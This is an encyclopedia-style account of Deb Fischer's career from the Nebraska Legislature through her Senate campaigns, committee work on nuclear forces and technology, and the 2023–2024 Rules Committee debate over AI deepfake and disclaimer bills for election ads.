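# Deb Fischer's career from the Nebraska Legislature to the Senate Rules Committee

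## School board and Nebraska Legislature, 1990–2012

Deb Fischer, a rancher and Republican, has represented Nebraska in the US Senate since January 3, 2013. She previously served on a rural school board for fourteen years and in the Nebraska Legislature from January 2005 to January 2013. From January 2023 to January 2025 she was the ranking member of the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration (the Rules Committee), which handles federal election law, campaign finance law and the running of the Senate. There she blocked two bills on the use of artificial intelligence in political advertising.

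The chair of a Senate committee comes from the party that controls the Senate, runs the committee, and in practice decides which bills get a hearing or a vote. The ranking member is the committee's senior senator from the minority party, who leads that party's members on the committee but cannot schedule anything.

### The Unicameral

The Nebraska Legislature, known as the Unicameral, is the only state legislature with a single chamber. Its 49 members are called senators, though they are state officials. Because there is no second chamber to catch mistakes or kill a bill, each bill goes through three rounds: general file, select file and final reading. Passage takes 25 votes. Opponents can filibuster a bill by prolonging debate, and supporters can end the filibuster only with a cloture motion, which needs 33 votes.

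Ballots for the Unicameral show no party labels. All candidates for a seat run in one primary in May, and the top two meet in a runoff in November, so two Republicans can face each other in the final round. Members still have party loyalties, and in early 2011 Republicans held a sizable advantage in the officially nonpartisan chamber, according to *Nebraska could repeal its Electoral Voting law*, an article in the online elections encyclopedia Ballotpedia. But the parties do not organize the chamber, so its committees have chairs and no ranking members. Nebraska limits state senators to two consecutive four-year terms.

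### From the school board to District 43

Fischer earned a degree in education from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln in 1988 and entered politics through the Valentine Rural High School Board of Education, in the ranching country of northern Nebraska. She served on the board from 1990 to 2004 and was also president of the Nebraska Association of School Boards, according to an Iowa State University biography. Governor Mike Johanns appointed her to the Nebraska Coordinating Commission for Postsecondary Education, where she served from 2000 to 2004. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' records, also lists a seat on a state school finance review committee and a 1999 lifetime achievement award from the school boards' association.

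In 2004 Jim Jones, the state senator for District 43, chose not to run again, and seven candidates ran for the seat. The district was the largest in the state by area, covering twelve counties of the Sandhills region and part of a thirteenth. Kevin Cooksley, a rancher, came first in the May primary with 2,264 votes, less than 26% of the total. Fischer came second with 2,226, and Warren Arganbright, a county attorney, missed the runoff with 2,023.

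Fischer won the November runoff by 128 votes, 8,178 to 8,050, or 50.4% to 49.6%. Based on the vote counts in Ballotpedia's *Nebraska State Senate elections, 2004*, only one other race for the Unicameral that year was closer. She had finished the first round 38 votes behind the leader, who would have taken the seat if there had been no runoff. Four years later she ran unopposed for reelection.

In office, she did a weekly radio show on seven stations and wrote a weekly column for several of the district's newspapers. Her main post was chair of the Transportation and Telecommunications Committee. A Nebraska Legislature floor transcript shows that she led it by March 2007, and the Legislature's *Legislative Journal* (2012) shows that she still led it five years later.

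Much of the committee's business was technical. The state's One-Call law, for example, requires people to notify a central hotline before they dig. In January 2011, an informal opinion from the attorney general cast doubt on the scope of the law's agricultural exemption. That May, Senator Galen Hadley of Kearney proposed that the committee study whether the exemption should cover outside contractors who take soil samples (Nebraska Legislature, *Legislative Journal*, 2011). In March 2012, Fischer and five committee colleagues proposed a broader study of the law.

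### The smoking ban and the ultrasound law

Fischer lost the best-known fight of her first term. In 2007 she helped lead a filibuster against Legislative Bill 395 (LB395), a statewide ban on smoking in indoor workplaces and public places. Joel Johnson of Kearney, a retired surgeon, sponsored the bill. It survived the first round of debate that March, but in the second round opponents won an amendment that let towns and cities opt out. Stoddard (2008) reported in *Smoking ban to be debated in Legislature* that Senator Mick Mines of Blair had negotiated the amendment.

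The filibuster had not stopped Johnson's bill, but that amendment led him to pull it from the agenda in late May, with two days left in the session. He complained that it had turned into a "patchwork of provisions and enforcement problems," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawmaker drops smoking ban proposal* (2007). It is hard to tell whether the filibuster had helped Mines win the concession.

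Johnson came back the next year determined to remove the opt-out or drop the bill. Before the session, the *Omaha World-Herald* asked every state senator whether Nebraska should ban smoking in public buildings and workplaces. Twenty-one answered yes, and seven more said they would accept a ban with a local opt-out. Stoddard reported that Fischer was one of five who answered no. Another, Phil Erdman of Bayard, argued that private businesses should decide. The remaining 16 were undecided, gave no answer or skipped the survey, so the outcome looked uncertain.

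The statewide smoking ban passed 34–14 on February 22, 2008, by Vote Smart's tally, one vote more than cloture would have required. It covered workplaces, including restaurants, bars and gaming facilities, and was to take effect on June 1, 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Approval of Nebraska Smoke-Free Legislation Is Historic Win for Health* (2008). Fischer and her allies had delayed a statewide rule for about a year.

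On abortion, Fischer sided with a large majority. In 2009 she was one of 14 co-sponsors of LB675, which requires abortion providers who perform an ultrasound to display the image where the woman can easily see it, at least an hour before the abortion. The woman may choose whether to look. The law also requires providers to inform her of the medical risks. Baptist Press reported that the National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, considered Nebraska's law stronger than laws in other states because those had required providers only to offer the image or to show it on request.

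The hearing on the bill drew the organizations that usually contest abortion law. The Nebraska Legislature's committee record lists the Nebraska Catholic Conference and Nebraskans United for Life among the supporters. The opponents included Planned Parenthood and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, but also the Nebraska Psychological Association and a Methodist hospital system. The Legislature passed the bill 40–5 on May 29, 2009, and Governor Dave Heineman signed it the same day.

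### The Build Nebraska Act

Fischer's largest piece of state legislation concerned highway funding, which fell within her committee's subject area. Until 2011, Nebraska paid for its highways entirely from user fees, chiefly the fuel tax. Roads & Bridges' *Nebraska to supplement highway funding* (2011) reported estimates that highway needs would exceed available money by $9.2 billion over the next 20 years. Fischer's bill gave roads a fixed share of a tax unrelated to driving.

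Her bill, LB84, was originally more ambitious than the resulting law. She proposed setting aside half a percentage point of Nebraska's 5.5% sales tax for roads for 20 years. The bill would also have let the state borrow up to $500 million for construction if voters approved a constitutional amendment allowing sales tax money to repay the bonds. The set-aside would not start until 2013. According to Strictly Business, a Nebraska business magazine, the delay would give state revenue time to recover from the recession and the roads department time to prepare projects it had shelved.

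Opponents immediately objected that LB84 would take money from the rest of the budget. Sales tax revenue goes to the state's General Fund, which pays for schools, human services and other programs, unless the law assigns it elsewhere. Senator Jeremy Nordquist of Omaha calculated that the bill would take $260 million out of that fund in every two-year budget. Revenue would have to grow by at least 8% to cover the loss, but the forecast was 5.2%. "I don't want to build a budget on hopes, dreams and prayers," he told the chamber. Danielle Conrad of Lincoln pointed out that the state already faced a shortfall of more than $900 million, and called the bill the largest earmark in Nebraska's history.

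Fischer replied that a lasting commitment to roads would foster economic development and that the projects would create 40,000 construction jobs. On March 25, 2011, her side invoked cloture by 36 votes to 12, with 33 needed to end debate, and moved the bill to the second round, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Cloture invoked, proposal to direct sales tax to roads advances*.

In April, her amendment halved the set-aside to a quarter of a percentage point and removed the borrowing. The new version would raise about $63 million in its first year. Opponents kept proposing alternatives. The Nebraska Legislature's *Bill diverting sales tax revenues to roads projects reduced, advanced* reports the votes on them, which show fairly precisely what the argument was about.

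LeRoy Louden of Ellsworth, one of the bill's introducers, wanted to raise the gas tax by five cents instead, so that road users would keep paying for roads. Fischer answered that the gas tax base was shrinking because cars were burning less fuel and some were using other sources of power. Louden's amendment got four votes. Heath Mello of Omaha proposed taking half of the surplus that the state moves into its cash reserve in good years, which would have averaged $47 million a year since 2001. Fischer opposed that as unreliable, and it failed 10–33.

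Conrad's amendment came closest to passing, losing 13–18. It would have allowed the Unicameral to appropriate up to $65 million, almost exactly the sum Fischer wanted, for the new highway fund when the money was available, but would not have guaranteed it. By then, the two disagreed over whether future legislatures should have to weigh roads against schools each time they wrote a budget. Conrad thought they should, and argued that the bill amounted to an unconstitutional earmark of general funds. Fischer thought past legislatures had made that choice badly. She told the chamber that they had failed to provide enough for maintenance and construction, and that without new revenue the state's highways and bridges would fall into disrepair.

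The bill passed 33–10 on May 11, 2011, with six members not voting, according to LegiScan's *NE LB84* (2011). Heineman had called the original plan bold but risky and unaffordable. He signed the smaller plan on May 17, still worried about revenue, and called signing it "a difficult decision," Roads & Bridges' *Concerned Neb. governor signs road-funding measure* (2011) reported.

The final text of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 84* (2011) leaves the sales tax rate unchanged, so a shopper who spends $100 still pays $5.50 in tax. From July 1, 2013 until July 1, 2033, 25 cents of that $5.50 goes to roads. The state puts 85% of the 25 cents into a new State Highway Capital Improvement Fund and the other 15% into the Highway Allocation Fund, which supports city and county roads. At least a quarter of the money in the new fund must go to the state's expressway system and federally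 designated high-priority corridors. Hadley had reminded colleagues that the state promised those expressways 20 years earlier. The Department of Roads decides how to spend the rest, but only on building, expanding or reconstructing state highways and bridges. Routine maintenance is not included, so the new fund could help pay for it only indirectly, by freeing up fuel-tax money.

Fischer estimated the yield at about $70 million a year. The trade magazine *Land Line* put it at $65 million, or $1.3 billion over the life of the act, which is roughly a seventh of the $9.2 billion gap. Nordquist and Conrad were right that this money came out of general revenue, but Fischer's argument never depended on denying it. The arrangement remained in place after she left the Unicameral. A bill to repeal it, LB671, got a committee hearing in February 2016 and went no further, according to a legislative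 summary by the lawyers Levy and Girthoffer.

### The voter identification vote

Election law, which would later be her responsibility on the Rules Committee, came up near the end of Fischer's state career. LB239, from Charlie Janssen of Fremont, would have required voters to show identification at the polls. As first written, it let voters without photo identification cast a provisional ballot, which would count if they produced the identification within ten days. Under a pending amendment, election offices would mail a card to every registered voter who had no driver's license or state ID, and those voters could show the card instead of photo identification. Janssen estimated that they made up about 2% of registered voters.

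Janssen argued that a single illegal vote could decide a close race. Burke Harr of Omaha wanted the state to find out whether it had a fraud problem before burdening a constitutional right. Bill Avery of Lincoln expected the burden to fall on poor, elderly, disabled and student voters. Tanya Cook of Omaha called the voter ID bill "Jim Crow lite," which Scott Lautenbaugh, also of Omaha, found "patently offensive." After eight hours of debate over three days, Janssen moved for cloture on March 28, 2012. Fischer voted for it. The motion failed 30–16, three votes short, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Cloture attempt on voter ID bill fails*.

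By voting for cloture, which ends debate, Fischer sided with those trying to advance a voter identification law, though a senator can vote for cloture without supporting the bill itself. She was already running for the US Senate by then. Term limits barred her from seeking a third term in the Unicameral that year, and she resigned her seat on January 2, 2013.

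## Election to the US Senate and the first two terms, 2012–2022

### The 2012 Republican primary

Fischer entered the US Senate race in late June 2011, six months before the Democratic incumbent, Ben Nelson, announced his retirement. Two better-known Republicans, state attorney general Jon Bruning and state treasurer Don Stenberg, were already running, according to Democracy in Action, a website that documents campaigns. In late March 2012, seven weeks before the primary, Public Policy Polling had Bruning at 46%, Stenberg at 18% and Fischer at 12%.

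Fischer had raised less than $440,000 by primary day, including $35,000 of her own money, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Super PAC cash plays big role in Nebraska Senate race* (2012). Among her opponents, Stenberg had raised about $750,000 and Bruning more than $3.6 million, over eight times her total.

Outside groups spent another $2 million or more on advertising, nearly half of it on attacks against Bruning. The Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, supported Stenberg. Its super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate its ads with a candidate, spent about $725,000 on ads against Bruning. The Senate Conservatives Fund, led by Senator Jim DeMint of South Carolina, spent more than $947,000 promoting Stenberg. Bruning fell in the polls and Fischer, whom hardly anyone had attacked, rose, while Stenberg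 made no gains.

Fischer herself got help only in the last week, when Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential nominee, and Representative Jeff Fortenberry of Nebraska endorsed her. Over the final weekend, a super PAC funded by Joe Ricketts, the founder of the brokerage TD Ameritrade, spent about $250,000 on two ads. One accused Bruning of getting rich in office, and the other presented Fischer as a rancher, a mother and a "conservative outsider."

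How much the late help mattered is unclear. Brian Baker, who ran Ricketts's group, told the Center for Public Integrity that Fischer was surging "well before we decided to place any ads." The polls partly support him. We Ask America had her at 26% on May 6, about twice her March figure in the other firm's poll but still 16 points behind Bruning. A week later the same firm had her ahead, 39% to 34%. Most of the swing came in the week when the endorsements and the Ricketts ads arrived almost together, so their effects can't be separated using the polls.

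On May 15 Fischer won with 79,941 votes (41.0%). Bruning received 70,067 (35.9%) and Stenberg 36,727 (18.8%), with three minor candidates sharing the rest. She did not need a majority because there was no runoff. In her race for the Unicameral eight years earlier, she had finished second before winning in a runoff.

Bruning and Stenberg together took 54.8% of the Republican primary vote, but either man might still have lost to Fischer in a two-way race. Bruning trailed her by 9,874 votes. If Stenberg had dropped out and all 36,727 of his voters had chosen between the other two, Bruning would have needed at least 23,301 of them, or 63.4%, to overtake Fischer. If a fifth of them had stayed home, he would have needed about 67% of the rest.

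It seems unlikely that Stenberg's voters would have favored Bruning over Fischer by nearly two to one, though nobody can rule it out because vote totals do not record second choices. Stenberg's allies had spent months telling conservatives not to trust Bruning. After the primary, the Club for Growth said it had considered Bruning "the least dependable candidate" on limited government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fischer scores Nebraska GOP Senate upset*. The club had not backed Fischer, but it was pleased that she had beaten him. The three-way race probably helped Fischer more through the advertising it produced than by dividing the vote.

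### The race against Bob Kerrey

Fischer's Democratic opponent was Bob Kerrey, a former governor who had held the same Senate seat from 1989 to 2001 and then moved to New York to run The New School, a university. On primary night, Fischer made an issue of his absence from Nebraska, telling supporters that the state needed "somebody who is a Nebraskan," as NHPR's *Little-Known Lawmaker Upsets GOP's Senate Plans In Nebraska* (2012) reported.

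Democrats criticized Fischer over her family's ranch. It paid less than $5,000 a year to graze cattle on about 11,000 acres of federal land, when comparable private grazing would have cost more than $110,000, according to the Associated Press' *'Rancher' has pros, cons for Fischer's Senate run* (2012). Fischer replied that the family paid what the government billed and followed its rules, and said she was open to auctioning federal grazing rights.

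HuffPost reported that Kerrey also spent $330,000 on an ad about a 1995 lawsuit in which the Fischers tried and failed to gain title to land belonging to an elderly couple next door. Fischer replied with an ad saying that the family had needed to clarify a boundary and had followed the ruling, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Fischer and Kerrey differ on substance, style*.

The attacks seemed to be working by late October. An *Omaha World-Herald* poll showed Fischer leading by three points, and Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator from Nebraska, endorsed Kerrey. Kevin Smith, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, told Roll Call (*GOP Dismisses Bob Kerrey, but Continues to Invest*, 2012) that the ads had probably swayed some independents. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Fischer's campaign disputed the public polls and released its own, which showed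 her leading by 16 points.

Fischer won on November 6 by 15.5 points, almost exactly matching the campaign's poll. She received 455,593 votes (57.8%) to Kerrey's 332,979 (42.2%) and carried 88 of the state's 93 counties, although Kerrey's campaign spent $6.1 million to her campaign's $5.1 million. She was the only Republican to take a Senate seat from the Democrats that year and the first woman elected to a full Senate term from Nebraska.

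### Reelection in 2018 and the two-term pledge

Fischer's 2018 race was much easier. She won the Republican primary with 75.8% against four opponents. The Cook Political Report's *The following Bottom Lines have been updated following this week's Senate primaries* described her voting record as conservative and her first term as free of serious errors. In November she beat Jane Raybould, a Democratic member of the Lincoln City Council, by 57.7% to 38.6%, with 3.6% going to a Libertarian.

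Her share of the vote had hardly changed since 2012, but her margin grew to 19 points because the Democratic share fell. She lost the counties that contain Omaha and Lincoln, the state's two largest cities, but made up for those losses nearly everywhere else. In Grant County, in the Sandhills, she won 282 of the 301 votes.

That would have been Fischer's last election if she had kept a pledge she reportedly made in the 2012 race to serve at most two six-year terms. Heartland Signal's *Nebraska Sen. Deb Fischer backs out of two-term pledge* (2024), an article critical of her, reported the pledge. The 2012 articles by Roll Call, the Associated Press and NHPR do not mention it, so its original wording and any conditions remain uncertain. When the Omaha television station KETV asked her about the pledge in 2024, Fischer did not deny it and explained why she had changed her mind.

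The pledge also fits her record at the time. Fischer voted no when a Nebraska Legislature committee advanced, 6–3, a proposal for the November 2012 ballot that would have let state senators serve three consecutive terms instead of two. In 2015, she co-sponsored a US Senate resolution endorsing a constitutional amendment on term limits, according to Heartland Signal. The version promoted by the group U.S. Term Limits would allow three terms in the House and two in the Senate, according to OnTheIssues' *Deb Fischer Government Reform*.

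Supporting such an amendment is different from promising to leave, because the amendment would bind every senator, while a personal pledge makes only one state lose seniority. Fischer relied on that difference in 2024, when she told KETV that she had "learned how the place works" and that term limits need a "level playing field." The argument has some merit, since senior senators get the best committee posts. But seniority worked the same way in 2012, when Fischer was already an experienced legislator who had chaired a committee.

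### Committee seats

Fischer joined the Armed Services and Commerce committees in 2013 and kept both seats throughout her first two terms. She chaired subcommittees while Republicans controlled the Senate, from January 2015 to January 2021.

| Committee | Member, up to 2022 | Subcommittee posts |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | From 2013 | Chair, Emerging Threats and Capabilities, 2015–17; chair, Strategic Forces, 2017–21; ranking member, Strategic Forces, from 2021 |
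| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | From 2013 | Chair of the panel on surface transportation, 2015–21; its ranking member from 2021 |
| Environment and Public Works | During her first term | |
| Indian Affairs | 2013–15 | |
| Small Business and Entrepreneurship | 2015–17 | |
| Rules and Administration | From 2017 | |
| Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry | From 2018 | |
| Select Committee on Ethics | From 2021 | |

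From 2015 she was also part of the Republican leadership, as counsel to the party's leader, Mitch McConnell. *About Deb*, from Fischer's Senate office, describes this advisory post as a way to bring Nebraskans' concerns to the leadership.

### Nuclear modernization

The Strategic Forces subcommittee covers nuclear weapons, missile defense and military space programs. Each year it helps write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy and authorizes spending on individual weapons. Separate appropriations bills provide the money.

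The subcommittee also oversees US Strategic Command, the headquarters that would carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Strategic Command is at Offutt Air Force Base in Bellevue, just south of Omaha, and some of the Air Force's nuclear missiles are in silos in western Nebraska, so Fischer also had a home-state interest in the subject. When she launched her 2018 campaign, she listed better facilities at Offutt among her first-term achievements, according to The Business Farmer's *Deb Fischer kicks of 2018 reelection bid*.

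Fischer wanted to replace all three parts of the US nuclear triad, the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers that can deliver nuclear weapons. The planned replacements are the Sentinel missile for the Minuteman III, Columbia-class submarines for the Ohio class, and the B-21 for older bombers.

Fischer argued for replacing the country's nuclear missiles and submarines largely because of their age and the risks of further delay. The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and planned to use it for about ten years. The Ohio-class submarines are nearing retirement, and a new submarine takes many years to build. Previous governments had put off the replacements, and more delay could leave the country with fewer working weapons while Russia finished modernizing its arsenal and China expanded its own. Fischer argued that this would weaken deterrence, the effort to prevent an attack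 by making retaliation certain.

The main counter-argument concerns the land-based missiles. William Perry, defense secretary under President Bill Clinton, argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the United States should scrap them. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who received warning of an attack would have only minutes to launch the missiles or risk losing them. Nobody could call back missiles launched on a false warning. Perry thought submarines and bombers were enough to deter an attack.

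That dispute depends on whether the silos add anything to the submarines, not on the missiles' age, since the government could retire an old missile without replacing it. Supporters of the triad say the silos do add something, because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of hardened targets in the middle of the country, and because the missiles would be insurance if an enemy learned to track submarines. Perry's objection does not apply to Fischer's case for new submarines, which is the stronger part of her argument.

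In October 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over 30 years. About $400 billion of that was for modernization, and most of the rest was for operating and maintaining the forces. In July 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of Sentinel at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, but decided to continue the program.

Congress kept funding all three replacements during Fischer's first two terms, under presidents of both parties. She also supported a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, which the Trump administration had proposed in 2018 and the Biden administration tried to cancel in 2022. Congress continued the program that year by authorizing $25 million for research.

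### Roads, trucks and the infrastructure law

On the Commerce Committee, Fischer continued the transport work she had done in the Unicameral. One of her first targets was the federal safety scores for trucking companies. The government based these published scores on inspections and crashes, but its own auditors found in 2014 that most small carriers had too few inspections for a reliable score. Fischer proposed an overhaul in a 2015 trucking bill, and that year's highway law, the FAST Act, adopted much of the idea. The law ordered an outside study and removed freight carriers' scores from public view until the government fixed the method. Safety groups objected that shippers and the public would lose a way to identify dangerous companies.

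Fischer's plan for federal highway money closely resembled the one she had pushed through in Nebraska. The federal Highway Trust Fund depends mainly on fuel taxes, which no longer cover what Congress spends on roads. Her Build USA Infrastructure Act, introduced in 2017, would have moved about $21 billion a year in customs revenue into the fund for five years. That money would otherwise have gone to the general budget, so her opponents' objection to the Nebraska plan applied to this bill too. The bill never reached a vote in the Senate.

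On August 10, 2021, Fischer was one of 19 Republican senators who voted for the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which included about $550 billion in new spending on roads, bridges, broadband and other projects. The Senate passed the bill 69–30. Nebraska's other senator, the Republican Ben Sasse, voted no. Republican opponents pointed to a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the bill would add $256 billion to deficits over ten years.

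Representative Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the bill in the House, and Senators Rob Portman and Kyrsten Sinema led the talks that produced the Senate's version. Some online profiles wrongly call Fischer the law's author. She contributed a smaller provision, which she had proposed in a separate bill. Truckers carrying livestock were already exempt from federal limits on driving hours near the start of a trip, and the law extended the exemption to the last 150 air miles.

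In *A Better Nebraska*, a 2024 campaign ad, Fischer said she had "helped build Nebraska by passing the infrastructure bill," which fairly describes her vote. The ad also credits her with the first paid family and medical leave law, a claim that needs more qualification. She and Angus King, an independent from Maine, wrote a proposal that became part of the 2017 tax law. It gives employers a tax credit worth 12.5% to 25% of the wages they pay to eligible workers on leave, for up to 12 weeks a year, but doesn't require them to offer paid leave.

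### The DIGIT Act and the DETOUR Act

Fischer's two best-known technology bills differed sharply in how much they required of companies. In 2016, she introduced the DIGIT Act (Developing Innovation and Growing the Internet of Things Act) with the Democrats Cory Booker and Brian Schatz and the Republican Kelly Ayotte. The bill dealt with connected devices, which are ordinary objects such as thermostats, tractors and medical monitors that collect data and send it over a network.

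The bill directed the Commerce Department to convene a working group of federal agencies to look for laws and rules that hindered connected devices and for ways the government could use the technology. A committee of outside experts would advise the group, which would report to Congress. The Federal Communications Commission, which manages the airwaves, would examine whether the devices would have enough radio spectrum. The bill put no obligations on manufacturers.

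The Senate passed versions of the DIGIT Act in 2017 and January 2020, but the House did not pass either as a separate bill. The bill's main provisions became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization act. The outside advisers delivered their report in October 2024, more than eight years after Fischer first introduced the bill.

In April 2019, Fischer and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. The bill would have restricted companies' use of "dark patterns," designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. A common example is a large, bright button for sharing personal data, with the option to refuse hidden several menus away.

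The bill covered online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. It would have prohibited them from designing an interface with "the purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices in order to obtain their consent or data. Because a substantial effect was enough, regulators would not have had to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. The bill would also have prohibited designs that encouraged compulsive use by children under 13, including videos that play automatically without the user's consent.

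Companies would also have needed informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments. They would have had to set up independent boards to review such research, and to tell users at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would have enforced the rules. An industry body registered with the commission could have developed more detailed standards.

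Nearly every interface influences its users, so it was hard to define what the bill should restrict. Its definition of behavioral research was broad enough that it might have covered many of the routine tests in which companies show different versions of a page to different people to see which works better. A strict reading would have required consent for trivial changes, while a loose one could have let companies relabel manipulative experiments as product testing. The bill left much of this question to the commission and the industry body.

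The DETOUR Act went to the Commerce Committee, where Fischer sat in the majority, but the committee did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Warner and Fischer introduced a new version in December 2021 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. That version expired in January 2023, also without a committee vote.

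## Ranking Republican on the Rules Committee, 2023–2024

Roy Blunt of Missouri, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, retired in January 2023. Four of the remaining Republicans had served on the committee longer than Fischer, but each took or kept a bigger job that winter. Mitch McConnell led the Senate Republicans, while Ted Cruz, Shelley Moore Capito and Roger Wicker were the ranking members of Commerce, Environment and Public Works, and Armed Services. A senator can generally lead only one committee at a time, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *118th Congress*, so Fischer was next in line.

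Besides campaigns and voting, the committee's work covers disputed Senate elections, the Senate's own rules and its buildings, including office assignments, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*. It had nine Democrats and eight Republicans, so the Democrats could send any bill to the full Senate over Fischer's opposition if they voted together. On the Senate floor, however, a single senator has considerable power because the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, which lets it pass a measure or confirm a nominee without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

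The Senate usually confirms senior military promotions in large groups by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, began objecting in February 2023 to protest a Pentagon policy of paying travel costs for troops seeking abortions, and hundreds of promotions piled up. In November, the Rules Committee voted 9–7, along party lines, for a temporary rule that would have let the Senate confirm them in groups despite an objection. The full Senate never voted on the rule because Tuberville gave up most of the blockade in December. Fischer also sat on the six-member congressional committee that planned the January 2025 presidential inauguration. Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Rules Committee, also led the inaugural committee.

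Fischer had already voted on the main disputes that followed the 2020 presidential election. In the session that began on January 6, 2021, she voted against the objections to Joe Biden's electoral votes from Arizona and Pennsylvania. That May she voted against taking up a bill to create an independent commission on the attack on the Capitol. The motion got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

In September 2022 the Rules Committee approved the Electoral Count Reform Act, 14–1. The act made it harder for members of Congress to challenge a state's electoral votes and confirmed that the vice president cannot reject them. Cruz cast the only vote against the bill, so Fischer did not vote against it in committee. But the committee had 18 members, so the tally alone does not show whether she voted for it.

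### The September 2023 hearing

Klobuchar held a hearing on AI and elections on September 27, 2023. Two weeks earlier she had introduced a bill against deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to make a real person seem to say or do something they did not. In one recent deepfake, Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say that Republicans should not be allowed to vote.

According to the Senate Rules Committee's official transcript, *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), Fischer wanted Congress to examine how existing laws applied to AI, but she did not rule out a new one. She saw dangers in AI but also benefits, such as helping campaigns reach voters more efficiently and helping check whether a video was authentic. Her main concern was free speech, and she warned against "well-intentioned regulations rushed into law."

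Three of the five witnesses wanted federal action. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, feared that AI would make old tricks more convincing. He recalled a leaflet that told people whose surnames began with M or later to vote on Wednesday, a day late. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, proposed banning fraudulent AI content and adding new disclosure rules. Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, testified that election disinformation disproportionately targeted communities of color.

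Fischer introduced the other two witnesses, who were more skeptical. Neil Chilson, of the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, pointed out that phone cameras, editing software and translation tools all use AI, so a disclosure rule could cover every campaign ad. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, argued that the First Amendment protects even false political speech. He added that a law aimed only at AI would miss deceptive editing done by older means.

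Fischer directed all her spoken questions to Chilson and Cohn. She asked Chilson what a ban or a broad disclosure rule would do in practice. He expected campaign lawyers to be cautious, especially if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, and thought this would "chill a lot of speech." Fischer suggested that disclaimers would also make ads more expensive by using up paid airtime. Chilson agreed and added that disclaimers could make it harder for small campaigns to compete. When she asked about his proposal to judge outcomes instead of tools, he said Congress should define the kind of deception it was worried about, regardless of the software used to produce it.

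Fischer asked Cohn whether an extra disclaimer for AI would violate the First Amendment. He replied that existing disclaimers tell voters who is speaking, and that a notice on nearly every ad would leave them as suspicious of honest ads as of deceptive ones. She also asked about the "reasonable person" test, which Klobuchar's bill used to decide whether media was deceptive. Cohn thought the test was unsuitable for political speech because people's education and digital skills affect what they believe.

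These answers gave Fischer a good case against broad rules but a weaker one against a narrow ban. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked the panel to imagine an opponent releasing a realistic video of Fischer saying things she had never said. Cohn agreed in principle that the law could forbid some such fakes but doubted that anyone could draft a ban narrow enough to survive in court. Potter thought it could be done. He would have allowed ads that clip or misinterpret a candidate's real words and banned those that make a candidate appear to say invented ones.

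### Three bills and the May 2024 votes

By spring 2024, Klobuchar had three bills. The committee took them up on May 15 at a markup, a meeting where members amend bills and vote on whether to send them to the full Senate.

The deepfake bill would have banned anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Under the approved text of the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), the AI-generated media must appear authentic. It must also either give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding" than the original would, or lead them to believe that it accurately shows words or actions that never happened.

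Satire and parody were exempt, and so were news outlets that warned their audiences about the material. Candidates could sue for damages or for an order to stop distribution. They would have had to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

The disclaimer bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024*, would have required a notice on paid political ads containing images, audio or video created or materially altered with generative AI. It would not have banned any ads. An audio ad would have needed a four-second spoken notice, and a video with sound would also have needed on-screen text throughout. Violators could have been fined up to $50,000 per ad.

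The guidelines bill dealt with election offices instead of campaigns. The U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024) would have given the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections, 60 days to issue voluntary guidelines on cybersecurity, false information and the uses of AI in running elections. The committee added to the bill a study of AI in the 2024 elections.

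The committee also amended the other two bills in ways that answered some of the criticism. It removed a provision of the deepfake bill that treated every violation as "defamation per se," which generally spares the victim from having to prove harm. Chilson had warned at the hearing that this provision would make campaign lawyers cautious. The committee also limited the disclaimer bill to paid communications. Fischer still thought both bills "miss the mark," according to the law firm Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024).

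The committee approved the deepfake and disclaimer bills by 9–2 votes and the guidelines bill by 11–0, according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills*. Only Democrats voted for the first two bills, although the Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group, called those votes bipartisan. Six of the eight Republicans were absent, according to the technology news site MeriTalk.

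The 9–2 counts also left out proxy votes, which absent senators cast through a colleague. McConnell and Cruz voted against the two bills by proxy, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. Adding their votes makes the split 9–4, and it would have been 9–8 if the other four absent Republicans had also voted no. The guidelines bill did have support from both parties, including McConnell's proxy vote, Axios (2024) reported.

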